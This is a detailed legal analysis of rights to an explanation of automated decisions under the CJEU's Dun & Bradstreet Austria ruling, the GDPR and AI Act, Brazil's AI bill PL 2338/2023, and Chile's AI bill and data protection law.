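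The Court suggested this only as a possibility and left the assessment to the national court. It did not hold that a counterfactual is always enough, or that controllers must provide one. The suggestion still appeals to firms because a controller can produce a counterfactual by rerunning the system with altered data, without disclosing the formula or knowing how the model works internally.

A counterfactual can be correct and still mislead, as Günther and colleagues show with an imaginary loan applicant. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan, so she plans to save the difference over two years. She assumes that a higher balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns a little more. With a simple model, both assumptions may be right. With a complex one, having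 a slightly higher balance or being a year older could lead to another refusal, and she couldn't learn this from the bank's explanation.

Their remedy is an "explanation card" that states how far a person can rely on the counterfactual. In an example based on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It adds that this advice still holds if she saves more, as long as she doesn't open a current account, that her housing makes no difference, and that changing jobs might alter the outcome. The card is longer than the single sentence it replaces but probably still concise enough for Article 15, and it describes the system's behaviour much more accurately.

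The CJEU, however, was concerned with contesting a decision already taken, rather than with succeeding next time. An applicant who learns that more savings would have helped knows what to do in future, but she still doesn't know whether her sex or address counted against her. A controller could choose the most harmless of many true counterfactuals. A national court that wants to protect the right to contest should therefore ask how the controller chose its counterfactuals, as well as whether they are correct.

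### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy since its first appeal. An Austrian statute supported that argument by excluding access, as a rule, if it would reveal a business or trade secret of the controller or of anyone else. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can easily meet that definition.

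The CJEU accepted that the right to an explanation is not absolute and that secrets deserve protection, but it held that the controller cannot decide alone what to withhold. A controller that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to personal data about third parties, such as the other customers' scores on the expert's list.

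The authority or court must do this weighing case by case. A member state cannot fix the result in advance, so the GDPR rules out a provision like the Austrian one. The Court also repeated a principle from the GDPR's recitals, that protecting secrets should not leave the person with no information. A judge might, for example, withhold the exact formula and still order the agency to name the factors that lowered CK's score.

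Firms have less to fear from this than from disclosure to the customer, since the staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy. The Vienna court had asked what rights the customer should have if only the judge sees the full information, and whether the judge must check independently that the controller's account is accurate. The CJEU's answer mentions only the weighing of interests, which leaves much open for the customer. A judge who has both the formula and the plain explanation could compare them, probably with an expert's help, but the judgment does not require this.

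### Accurate, intelligible and usable to contest

The judgment implies that an explanation must be accurate, intelligible to a layperson, and usable to contest the decision, although the CJEU never set out these requirements as a test. The table separates what the Court said from what one can reasonably infer.

| Requirement | The CJEU's words | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" | A plausible account of a different calculation fails, even if the controller believes it |
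| Intelligible | It must take a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" | An ordinary customer must be able to follow it without hiring an expert |
| Usable to contest | Its main purpose is to let the person "effectively" exercise the rights in Article 22(3) | It must identify the factors that decided the case, so that she can spot an error or an unlawful criterion |

Making an explanation easier to understand can make it less accurate. Suppose a bank's model uses 300 items of data, and the bank tells a customer that it refused her because of her income, her debts and two missed payments. Omitting the other 297 items keeps the explanation concise if those three account for the result, but makes it wrong if her postcode was decisive. The Court asks for "all relevant information", so a controller can probably leave out data that made little difference, but it must first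 know which data mattered.

Accuracy is also the requirement that the customer is least able to check. The Vienna court asked whether she must be able to verify that the decision was based on the information provided. The CJEU answered this question together with others, and its answer does not include such a right. It does mention her separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but that would reveal a wrong date of birth, not a false description of how the agency used it. A person who receives an explanation may therefore have to trust that it is accurate unless an authority or court investigates.

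The Vienna court had suggested that the explanation should enable CK to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way", but the CJEU wrote only "effectively". BEUC nevertheless interprets the judgment as requiring enough detail for consumers to recognise a possible infringement. It bases this partly on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court cited only when discussing disclosure in legal proceedings. BEUC's conclusion still follows fairly naturally from the purpose of the right to an explanation, because it is hard to contest a decision without seeing what may have gone wrong.

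BEUC also expects the same standard to apply to Article 86 of the AI Act because, it argues, the wording is the same. The wording is similar but not identical, since the GDPR refers to "meaningful information" and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations". The similar purpose of the two rights is a better argument. Until the CJEU interprets Article 86, it remains uncertain whether the three requirements apply there.

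### Proposed changes to the GDPR

As of early December 2026, the EU had not amended either article. The data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, is still under negotiation, unlike the AI part. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging legislators not to weaken data protection, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

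The Commission wanted Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A firm could also have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The digital rights network EDRi warned that this might make automated decisions easier to justify. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the member states' first draft had dropped the change. A later draft from May, by the Council of the EU (2026), amended Article 22 again and worded it as a right again, but its recitals still allowed a controller to automate a decision that a person could have taken.

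That draft did not alter Article 15. A change to Article 12, which governs how people exercise their rights, could affect explanations more. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might have used those words against an applicant who wanted an explanation to bring a discrimination claim. Under the May draft, the employer would instead have to demonstrate an "abusive intention", which would be much harder if the applicant only wants to know why the software rejected her.

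## Brazil's AI bill and its right to an explanation

Brazil's data protection law already entitles people to some information about automated decisions, much as the GDPR does. The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would add a right to an explanation of what a high-risk system decided, recommended or predicted. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023, and the Senate approved a heavily rewritten version on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that four senators voted against it and that the Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025.

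Quotations from the 2024 version follow the text that the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, submitted in *Complementação de Voto* a week before the vote. Two days later he accepted an amendment that leaves online content moderation to separate legislation. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that he also dropped two references to the integrity of information at the opposition's request. The full Senate then changed only the wording of Article 44. These changes don't seem to have affected the right to an explanation, since slides that the Câmara dos Deputados published for its committee on the bill summarise Articles 6 and 7 in the same terms.

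### What Article 20 of the data protection law already gives

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, lets people request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect their interests. This right expressly covers decisions that define a person's professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the organisation must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy.

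The phrase "criteria and procedures" in Article 20 of the LGPD is close to the "procedure and principles" in the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR. But Article 20 doesn't use the word "explanation". Brazilian scholars, including law professor De Laurentis of PUC-Campinas, have examined how viable a right to an explanation is under the LGPD.

The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in Europe when a recruiter looks through the ranked list before rejecting anyone. The review also doesn't have to involve a person, because in 2019 the president vetoed a paragraph that would have required it. A company can arguably use software to review an automated decision.

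Article 20 also allows the national data protection authority to audit the processing for discriminatory aspects if an organisation withholds the information as a trade secret. Suppose a lender rejects a customer's application and refuses to tell her how it scored her. The authority could investigate whether the model puts people from certain neighbourhoods at a disadvantage. But it doesn't have to, the audit covers only discrimination, and the article doesn't entitle the customer to the results. Even if she learned that the authority had found nothing unlawful, she might still not know why the lender rejected her. *Segredo de negócios, proteção de dados pessoais e inteligência artificial* (Fujimoto, 2023), a University of São Paulo dissertation, is about the tension between secrecy and explanation under the LGPD.

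### Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the bill

Article 5 applies to every AI system, whatever its risk. It gives people a right to know that they are interacting with AI, a right to privacy and data protection, and a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination. The information must be free, accessible and easy to understand, and must include standard icons or symbols. This is a notice duty, in the terms used for the EU. It exempts only systems that serve cybersecurity or cyberdefence exclusively, and has no counterpart to the AI Act's exception for obvious uses of AI. Article 19 adds that AI-generated content must carry an identifier so that others can check where it came from.

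The right to an explanation is in Article 6, which covers only high-risk systems. An affected person or group may obtain an explanation of "the decision, recommendation or prediction made by the system", contest that output, and ask for a review. They also have a right to human review of decisions. The explanation must contain "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, but the bill leaves the details to regulation.

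This right covers the system's output, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act covers the employer's decision. Under the Brazilian text, the rejected applicant could ask why the software gave her a score of 62, even if the recruiter had other reasons for rejecting her. That question is closer to what interpretability researchers study, because it concerns the system's behaviour.

Article 6 is also broader than Article 86 because it does not require the output to have legal or similarly significant effects. The bill's high-risk list includes AI that helps with medical diagnosis where there is a relevant risk to the patient, so a patient could ask for an explanation in many cases where Article 86 would give no right to one. The list also includes safety components in traffic control and electricity supply, which Article 86 excludes.

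Groups can also claim the right, and the bill defines an affected person or group as anyone "directly or indirectly" impacted by a system. Residents of a district that police software keeps flagging might ask about the pattern rather than one decision. An account of the general mechanism would suit their question better than the job applicant's, although Article 6 doesn't specify how an explanation to a group should differ from one to an individual.

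Article 7 requires the explanation to be free of charge and in simple, accessible language that helps the person understand "the result of the decision or prediction". It must also arrive within a reasonable time, which depends on the complexity of the system and the number of firms involved. The competent authority will set deadlines and may create a simplified procedure, taking into account the firm's size, especially if it is a small business or a start-up.

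Reading "result" as only the outcome would make little sense alongside Article 6, which lets the applicant contest the same output. Under that reading, a company could tell her only that her 62 is below the pass mark of 70. Gomes also replaced "information" with "explanation" in Article 7's paragraph on deadlines, to match the rest of the article. Although this was an editorial change, it suggests that the drafters didn't regard the two words as interchangeable. Still, "result" emphasises what the person can understand, and a technical report on a network's circuits would not meet Article 7 on its own.

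### Who has to answer

Article 6 creates the right without specifying who must provide the explanation. Its second paragraph refers to the "agent" of the high-risk system, a term the bill uses for providers, distributors and deployers. Under Article 17, all agents must ensure that affected persons can exercise their rights. Article 9 requires agents of high-risk AI to tell people how to do so, and Article 10 tasks the competent authority with issuing guidelines on exercising the rights against each kind of agent.

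The applicant might therefore be able to send her request to the software company as well as to the employer, unlike under Article 86 of the AI Act. Whether she would have a claim against the provider depends on guidelines that the authority has yet to write. The authority could well decide that people should always start with the deployer, if it wants to keep the procedure simple.

Public bodies have stricter duties. Article 23 requires them to guarantee citizens "human explanation and review" of AI decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests, and the competent official must provide it. The Portuguese adjective for "human" is plural, so it applies to both the explanation and the review, and an automatically generated letter would probably not be enough. The duty also applies to companies that run public services. It is consistent with *motivação*, officials'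 older duty to give reasons.

Public bodies must also record who used a high-risk system, for which case and for what purpose. If a benefits office uses software to flag suspicious claims, a lawyer could use that record to establish whether the software played any part in a claimant's case.

### Trade secrets and the state of the art

Two qualifications in Article 6 could considerably limit the explanation an affected person receives. Under the first paragraph, it must respect "commercial and industrial secrecy". Under the second, firms implement the rights "considering the state of the art of technological development", but must always take effective and proportionate measures.

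The secrecy clause limits what the explanation must contain, but the right remains. The information still has to be "sufficient", so a provider that withholds its formula should at least have to name the factors that lowered the score. But Articles 5 to 11 do not establish who decides what is secret. Under the GDPR an authority or court decides, and the LGPD at least allows an audit. Under the bill's chapter on rights, an applicant who doubts a claim of secrecy can complain to the competent authority or sue, alone or with others, but the authority or court would have to devise its own procedure for deciding the question.

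Article 4 defines the state of the art as "reasonable and available technical means", based on scientific and technological evidence and "consolidated good practices". A method that only two laboratories have used would probably not qualify, even if its results were impressive. Because the definition isn't tied to a date, the standard would rise if interpretability methods became reliable and common.

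For now, the clause is more likely to help firms. A bank could argue that nobody can yet reliably say why a large neural network produced a particular score, and that the law requires no more than current methods allow. The CJEU rejected a similar excuse under the GDPR, and a Brazilian court could reach much the same result through the duty to "always" take effective measures. On that reading, a bank that cannot explain its network's output with available methods would need another effective measure, such as having an employee reassess the application on stated criteria. But the bank would have an argument based on the bill's text that it wouldn't have under the GDPR.

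The history of the clause doesn't settle its meaning. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment that would have made the rights in Article 6 subject to secrecy, good faith, reasonableness, technical feasibility, relevance to the context and usefulness. Gomes rejected it, saying that the text already dealt with the matter in a balanced way. A consumer lawyer could argue that the Senate thereby refused to let firms plead that an explanation was technically unfeasible. But Gomes's reason suggests that he thought the existing qualifications were sufficient, not that he objected to limits of this kind.

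The right to human review in Article 6 has its own reference to context, risk and the state of the art, in addition to the general clause. This is odd, because a person's ability to review a file again depends little on technological progress. The extra wording may be left over from the 2023 bill, which used a similar phrase for human participation in decisions.

### Records and information for interpreting results

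Article 18 contains the main governance duties for high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must meet them "according to the state of the art" and with reasonable efforts, which are qualifications similar to those in Article 6.

| Duty under Article 18 | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Keep a record of governance measures during development, in order to inform the deployer | Document all relevant stages of the system's life cycle |
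| Logs | Record the system's operation so that its accuracy and robustness can be assessed | Use tools or processes that allow accuracy, robustness and discriminatory results to be assessed |
| Testing | Test for appropriate levels of safety | Document tests of reliability and safety |
| Human supervision | No specific item | Document how far human supervision contributed to the results |
| Interpretation | Take technical measures and supply information that allow others to interpret "results and functioning" | Make available information that allows others to interpret results and functioning, according to its technical capacities |

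The Brazilian interpretation duty goes further than its European counterpart in one respect, because its binding article covers the system's functioning (*funcionamento*). Article 13 of the EU AI Act refers to interpreting a system's *output*, and understanding how the system works is mentioned only in a recital. A provider that told the employer only what a score of 62 means and how often such scores are wrong would have explained the results, but arguably not the functioning.

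"Functioning" could mean something general, such as the data the system uses and the way it combines scores from several tests. The provider need only supply "adequate" information, and secrecy protections apply again. But of the two texts, the Brazilian one would be easier for a court to use as a basis for demanding some account of a model's internal workings.

Article 18 doesn't specify who should receive the deployer's information about results and functioning. Its reference to the deployer's technical capacities suggests that an employer without engineers owes less than a large bank. Such an employer would depend heavily on the provider, which must cooperate by giving information, assistance and "technical access". But the provider only has to do what is reasonably expected and necessary for the obligations "established in this article". The right to an explanation is in Article 6, so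 a provider might claim that it need not help the employer answer an applicant. Article 17 weakens this argument because it makes every agent responsible for people's rights.

An employer can also legally become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If a company buys software for sorting customer complaints and uses it to rank job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties and would have to explain how the software works, even though somebody else built it. Several senators wanted to exclude a change of purpose alone from this rule, but Gomes refused because a new purpose can itself change the level of risk.

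Article 8 requires that the people who supervise high-risk systems be able to "understand, interpret, decide and intervene". Firms need not provide human supervision if it is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then adopt effective alternatives.

Authorities get most of their information from the algorithmic impact assessment in Article 25, which examines how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The provider must share it with its sector's authority. The assessment must cover the system's risks and benefits, the countermeasures and how well they work, none of which necessarily requires looking inside the model. For general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk, Gomes added a duty to write technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that firms building on or using such a system understand how it works.

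### What the Senate narrowed

The bill Pacheco introduced gave anyone affected by an AI system the right to an explanation, regardless of the system's risk. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an unofficial English copy of that bill, shows that it also specified what an explanation should contain. The 2024 text leaves this almost entirely to regulation.

| Point | Bill of May 2023 | Text of December 2024 |
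|---|---|---|
| Systems covered by the right to an explanation | All | High-risk only |
| Who may ask | Affected persons | Affected persons and groups |
| Content | Criteria and procedures, main factors, logic of the system, its share in the decision, data used and their source, and weighting "when appropriate" | "Sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information |
| Time limit | 15 days, extendable once by another 15 | Reasonable time, with deadlines to be set by the authority |
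| Trade secrets | Not mentioned in the article on explanations | Explanation must respect them |
| State of the art | Qualifies human participation in decisions | Qualifies all the rights against high-risk systems |
| Initial risk assessment | Compulsory for providers | Optional good practice |
| Credit rating | High-risk | Not named |

The change most affects people who deal with systems outside the high-risk list. If a letting agency used software to rank prospective tenants, the 2023 bill would have let a rejected applicant ask for the main factors in the decision. Under the 2024 text, she would learn only that AI was involved, unless an authority classified renting as an essential service. She might still use the LGPD if no person took part in the decision.

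The high-risk list also became shorter. In 2023 its employment entry included software that distributes tasks, which could have covered an app that assigns deliveries to couriers. The 2024 entry covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of performance and behaviour, but no longer mentions distributing tasks. For that entry to apply, a courier who suddenly receives fewer jobs would have to show that the app was evaluating her as well as assigning work.

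At least one change favoured affected persons. The 2023 bill let them contest an output only if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. Article 6 of the later text has no such threshold, so they can more easily challenge a recommendation or prediction from a high-risk system.

The LGPD matters more now that the bill is less detailed. If software alone rejected the applicant, Article 20 of the LGPD entitles her to the criteria and procedures used, which is more specific than the bill's "sufficient" information. The bill expressly preserves her rights under the LGPD. Article 6 of the bill would help her most if a recruiter took part in the decision or if she wanted a person to review it.

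### Credit scoring

The 2023 bill listed systems that assess people's capacity for debt or establish their credit rating. The December 2024 list doesn't mention them. Idec (2024), a consumer organisation, had argued in its May analysis of a revised draft that credit scoring should count as high-risk.

A refused borrower could still try to rely on the entry for access to private and public services "considered essential". But the 2023 bill had both that entry and a separate one for credit, so a lender could argue that essential services never included credit and that the Senate removed the credit entry on purpose. This seems the stronger argument, although the borrower could reply that many people cannot obtain housing or start a business without a bank account or a loan.

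Regulators could also add credit scoring to the list later. Gomes describes the list as open and illustrative, and the Article 15 criteria for identifying new cases include discriminatory bias and harm to access to essential services. To add a case, regulators would have to allow public participation, analyse the regulation's impact, and let the affected industries comment. Until then, a customer in the position of CK, the Austrian woman refused a €10 phone contract, would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 6. She would have to rely on Article 20 of the LGPD, which explicitly covers credit profiles.

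Consumer law may help her in court. Idec points out that Brazil's Consumer Defence Code allows judges to reverse the burden of proof. A lender might then have to show that its system worked properly, instead of the customer having to prove that it did not.

### Criticisms from industry, the governing party and civil society

Industry opposition slowed the bill in the Senate. In late 2024, Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta among those resisting it. The digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil called the lobbying by powerful industrial sectors extremely worrying in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). It still supported the rapporteur's text as a balance between innovation and fundamental rights, but regretted setbacks for workers.

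Senators proposed amendments both to strengthen and to weaken the bill's protections, and most of those from the governing Workers' Party would strengthen them. The table compares these amendments with civil society groups' positions on the provisions that most affect explanations.

| Issue | Arguments for lighter duties | Arguments for stronger duties | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the labour guidelines as excessive bureaucracy | Workers' Party senators wanted human review of automated punishments and dismissals | Guidelines kept, human review not added to them |
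| Online platforms | Three senators wanted them off the high-risk list because the entry was too broad or harmful to free expression | A Workers' Party senator wanted to add platforms that distribute content to children on a large scale | Platforms removed |
| Initial risk assessment | Compulsory assessment burdens economic freedom, in the reasoning that Gomes adopted | Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants it to be compulsory | Optional |
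| Credit scoring | No amendment needed, since the entry was already gone | Idec wanted it on the high-risk list | Not listed |

Even without the rejected amendment on workers, a worker dismissed with the help of AI would have a right to human review under Article 6, because decisions to end an employment relationship are on the high-risk list. The amendment would have also put this guarantee into the labour guidelines, without the reference to the state of the art.

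The optional risk assessment could do more damage to the right to an explanation. That right applies only to high-risk systems, and a provider that skips the assessment has no record of whether its system is high-risk. An applicant would then have to argue herself that it is. Coalizão Direitos na Rede answers the objection that a mandatory assessment would hinder innovation by pointing out that the bill exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and that smaller firms could do a lighter version. The 2024 text does offer firms some incentives to carry out the assessment voluntarily, including priority in conformity checks, and the authorities for each sector may require one.

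### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies. A special committee is examining it, with Luisa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The Chamber has attached 37 other proposals to the bill. It is separate from the digital markets bill known as the "PL das Big Techs", which concerns the economic power of large platforms.

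On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote on the AI bill that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still drafting his report. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The vote has since been delayed until after the October elections.

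Agreement in advance is useful because, under the Brazilian constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first. If Ribeiro proposes a different Article 6 or 7, the Senate will have to consider the change before the bill can become law. Civil society groups are still asking for amendments, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) published its proposals in October 2025. The Senate's wording of the two articles remains the only version either house has adopted.

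## The Chilean bill and the Argentine proposals

Chile's AI bill covers much the same systems as Brazil's but seems to contain no equivalent of Brazil's right to an explanation. Argentina has no general AI law, only many competing bills. In both countries, a rejected job applicant's best claim to an explanation comes from data protection law. Chile's Congress has voted to postpone the relevant rule until October 2027, and Argentina's rule is based on a 2019 resolution by its regulator.

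### What the Chilean bill requires

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the bill, Boletín 16.821-19, in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies merged it with an earlier members' bill, Boletín 15.869-19, and passed the result in the second half of 2025. The government's covering message, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), argued that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems challenge traditional regulation, and proposed a model based on levels of risk, like the EU's.

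The Chamber cut the bill from 32 permanent articles to 18 before it reached the Senate, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a critique from the Catholic University of Chile (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025).

The bill calls the provider *proveedor* and the deployer *implementador*, and either can be a public body. An employer that uses purchased software to rank job applicants would be an *implementador*. Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), the Supreme Court's report on the original text, lists both as "operators", along with importers and distributors.

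Article 6 of the version before the Senate sorts uses of AI, rather than AI systems, into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. A company might therefore have no duties when it uses a language model to write job advertisements, but would have the duties for high-risk uses if it ranked applicants with the same model. "Use" here includes developing, testing and selling a system, so the class applies to the provider's work as well as the employer's.

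A use is high-risk if it poses a significant risk to people's fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone uses it improperly. The 2024 version also mentioned health, safety, the environment and consumer rights. The Chilean constitution already protects health and the environment, so removing these terms probably matters most for consumers. A customer like CK in the Austrian credit case would have had an easier argument under the 2024 wording.

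The Senate's summary, reported in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), lists education, employment, health and public order as areas with stricter obligations. Ranking job applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk. The summary doesn't list credit.

Article 8 of the 2024 text required high-risk systems to have risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, transparency mechanisms, human supervision and adequate security. This list follows Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act almost item by item. Two other articles required contingency measures and monitoring after sale. A breach of Article 8 was a serious infringement, with a fine of up to 10,000 UTM, an inflation-indexed unit that Chilean law uses for taxes and fines. The Chamber removed many of the original articles, so these details may have changed.

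If the "transparency mechanisms" follow Article 13 of the AI Act, they require that the employer be able to interpret the system's output. The documentation and logs would mainly serve the supervising authority. According to CNN Chile, the bill would let a public body audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM.

The notice duty applied to limited-risk systems such as chatbots. People had to be told, clearly and precisely, that they were interacting with a machine, unless this was obvious from the circumstances. But according to Poder Judicial's summary of Articles 11 and 12, operators only had to *procurar* (endeavour) to supply these systems in transparent conditions, which is weaker than the wording of Article 50 of the AI Act. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime were exempt, but those that the public uses to report crime were not.

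### What a rejected applicant could do under the Chilean bill

None of the duties in the Supreme Court's report entitles an affected person to an explanation of her own case. The university's critique recommends adding such a right, which suggests that the bill lacks one. The bill's principles include transparency and explainability, but a job applicant can demand little from an employer on the basis of a principle alone.

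Under the 2024 text, she could seek information indirectly by reporting the employer to the data protection agency, which was to enforce the law. The agency could demand records and had to give reasons for its final decision, so she might learn something about the software that the employer had no duty to tell her. But the agency's reasons would explain why it did or did not find an infringement, and the employer could have rejected her for a bad reason while meeting every duty in Article 8.

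The other route was a civil claim under Article 28, which let anyone harmed by the use of an AI system ask a court for compensation, an order to stop the harmful conduct, and publication of the judgment at the losing side's expense. The Poder Judicial report welcomed the use of a faster procedure for these claims. A faster procedure would not have made it much easier for an applicant to prove that the software harmed her, because the bill did not require anyone to tell her what it had done.

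People who deal with public bodies are better protected because Law 19.880 already requires officials to give reasons. But the El Mostrador opinion column *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out that Chile has no common rule requiring authorities to disclose when a high-risk system influenced a public decision. A family refused a housing subsidy could receive a properly reasoned letter and never learn that software had ranked it near the bottom of a list.

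### The Catholic University's critique

The critique objects to the whole design of the bill. It compares a framework law on AI to one on electricity or mathematics, because the risks depend on what people use the technology for. It favors amending the laws for each sector and dropping the risk classes.

On transparency, they complain that the bill's principles have no material content. They cite evidence to the Chamber that the description of transparency and explainability is too thin to apply in practice. That evidence came from the Consejo para la Transparencia, which oversees access to public information, and from Carlos Amunátegui. Amunátegui is also one of the critique's three authors, so the Consejo's support is more independent. The complaint seems fair in any case, because a judge deciding whether an employer's software was "explainable" would need to know to whom it must be explainable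 and in how much detail.

For systems used by public institutions, Amunátegui and colleagues propose that people should have a right to learn, in terms they can understand, the "reasons and grounds" for what the system predicted or recommended about them. They argue that explainability should not require every user to understand all of a system's processes and details. The proposed right is close to the *motivación* that Chilean officials must already give, but it covers the system's output as well as the official's decision.

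They also recommend four principles of explainability from a 2021 publication by Phillips and colleagues:

- The system supplies evidence for its results or processes.
- The explanation is understandable to the people who receive it.
- The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the result, or how it works.
- The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its result.

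The second and third principles resemble the requirements of intelligibility and accuracy in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. The fourth is a useful addition because it would require a benefits office, for example, to recognise that its software had been trained on data from very few self-employed claimants and might be unreliable for them.

This list is in some tension with the right to "reasons and grounds", since an official's sound grounds for a refusal may not be what determined the software's output. The critique doesn't explain how a public body would check that the two match. It does suggest several forms an explanation could take, drawn from a 2020 paper by Keller for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank.

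| Form of explanation | What the affected person learns | What remains unclear to her |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | How inputs usually relate to predictions | Why she got her result |
| Individual logic | The key factors in her own case | Whether the account is accurate |
| Counterfactual | What change in the data would have altered the result | Which of the many possible changes were left out |
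| Independent certification or audit | That an outsider checked the system, and the published results | Why she got her result |

Keller proposed choosing among these according to how strongly the decision affects the person. That is sensible for small matters, but a certificate would be a poor substitute for reasons when someone loses a benefit, because it shows only that the system works well in general and she wants to know whether it worked in her case.

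The critique's proposals for public bodies go further than the bill in one respect. Before using AI to allocate benefits, the state would have to register the system and obtain an audit report showing that it had been tested against minimum technical standards. Anyone interested could request the report. The reason given for this stricter treatment is that the state is harder to hold liable than a private firm.

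For private firms they prefer ordinary civil liability, in which the victim normally has to prove fault. A firm certified as complying with an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would be legally presumed to have been diligent. This would make the rejected applicant's position worse. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI, so an employer or provider could hold the certificate without anyone having examined why the software scored her as it did. Courts would be able to reverse the burden of proof in exceptional cases, for instance if the operator destroyed technical evidence or failed to keep its system traceable. That exception gives firms a reason to keep good records, but it doesn't entitle the applicant to see them.

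The bill's supporters have mostly defended its general approach. According to the critique, the science ministry under Boric maintained that the bill required no prior authorisation, only later compliance checks for high-risk uses. In June 2025 Camila Aguayo, an adviser to the minister, told the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) that the bill would provide legal certainty and align Chile with international standards (CCS, *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025*, 2025). CCS's slides, *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), list transparency and explainability among the guiding principles.

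Alignment with the EU is a reasonable argument where providers are concerned. A Chilean company that sells hiring software in Spain will have to meet Article 13 of the AI Act anyway, so a similar duty at home would add little work. But alignment doesn't resolve the complaint about vagueness. The EU has guidelines and technical standards to clarify its general wording, even if they are late, and a Chilean court would need something comparable.

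### The Kast government's replacement text

At the end of August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that Ximena Lincolao, science minister under President José Antonio Kast, considered the Boric bill "incongruente" (inconsistent). She announced a complete replacement inspired by the United States and Singapore rather than the EU. A week later, Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) reported that experts warned the difficulty would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

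In November the Senate's science committee had still not received the replacement, but it unanimously approved the idea of legislating, which sent the bill to the full Senate, as CNN Chile reported. Such a vote commits senators to regulating the subject but not to any particular article. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

The government filed its text that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as an enabling framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. If the Senate adopts it, the Chamber will have to vote on the changes. Gutiérrez and Hurtado were therefore probably right to doubt that the bill would become law in the form the Chamber passed, but Chile could still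 adopt some kind of AI law.

The replacement resembles the university's recommendations in its focus on the state and its treatment of penalties, though the ministry may or may not have taken these from the university. The replacement does not require prior authorisation, which is little or no change from the earlier bill if the previous ministry described that bill correctly.

Leaving penalties to other laws could make transparency duties much stronger in some sectors than in others. A duty to explain credit decisions might work well, because banks have a specialised regulator that can fine them. An employer's duty to explain how it ranked applicants would be only as strong as labour, anti-discrimination and data protection law made it. Data protection law would help applicants most, because it is the only one of the three that specifically covers automated decisions.

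### Law 21.719 and its postponement

Law 21.719, published in December 2024, largely rewrites Chile's 1999 data protection law and creates the data protection agency. The new Article 8 bis gives people the right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions that are based on automated processing of their personal data and that have legal effects on them or significantly affect them. It makes exceptions for contracts, express consent and cases authorised by law, much as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

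Even when an exception applies, the controller must provide safeguards, including information and transparency, human intervention, a chance for the person to give her point of view, a review of the decision, and a right to obtain an explanation. The Chilean article states the right to an explanation expressly, whereas its EU counterpart depends on the CJEU's reading of the GDPR. People may also request meaningful information about the logic applied as part of their right of access to their data.

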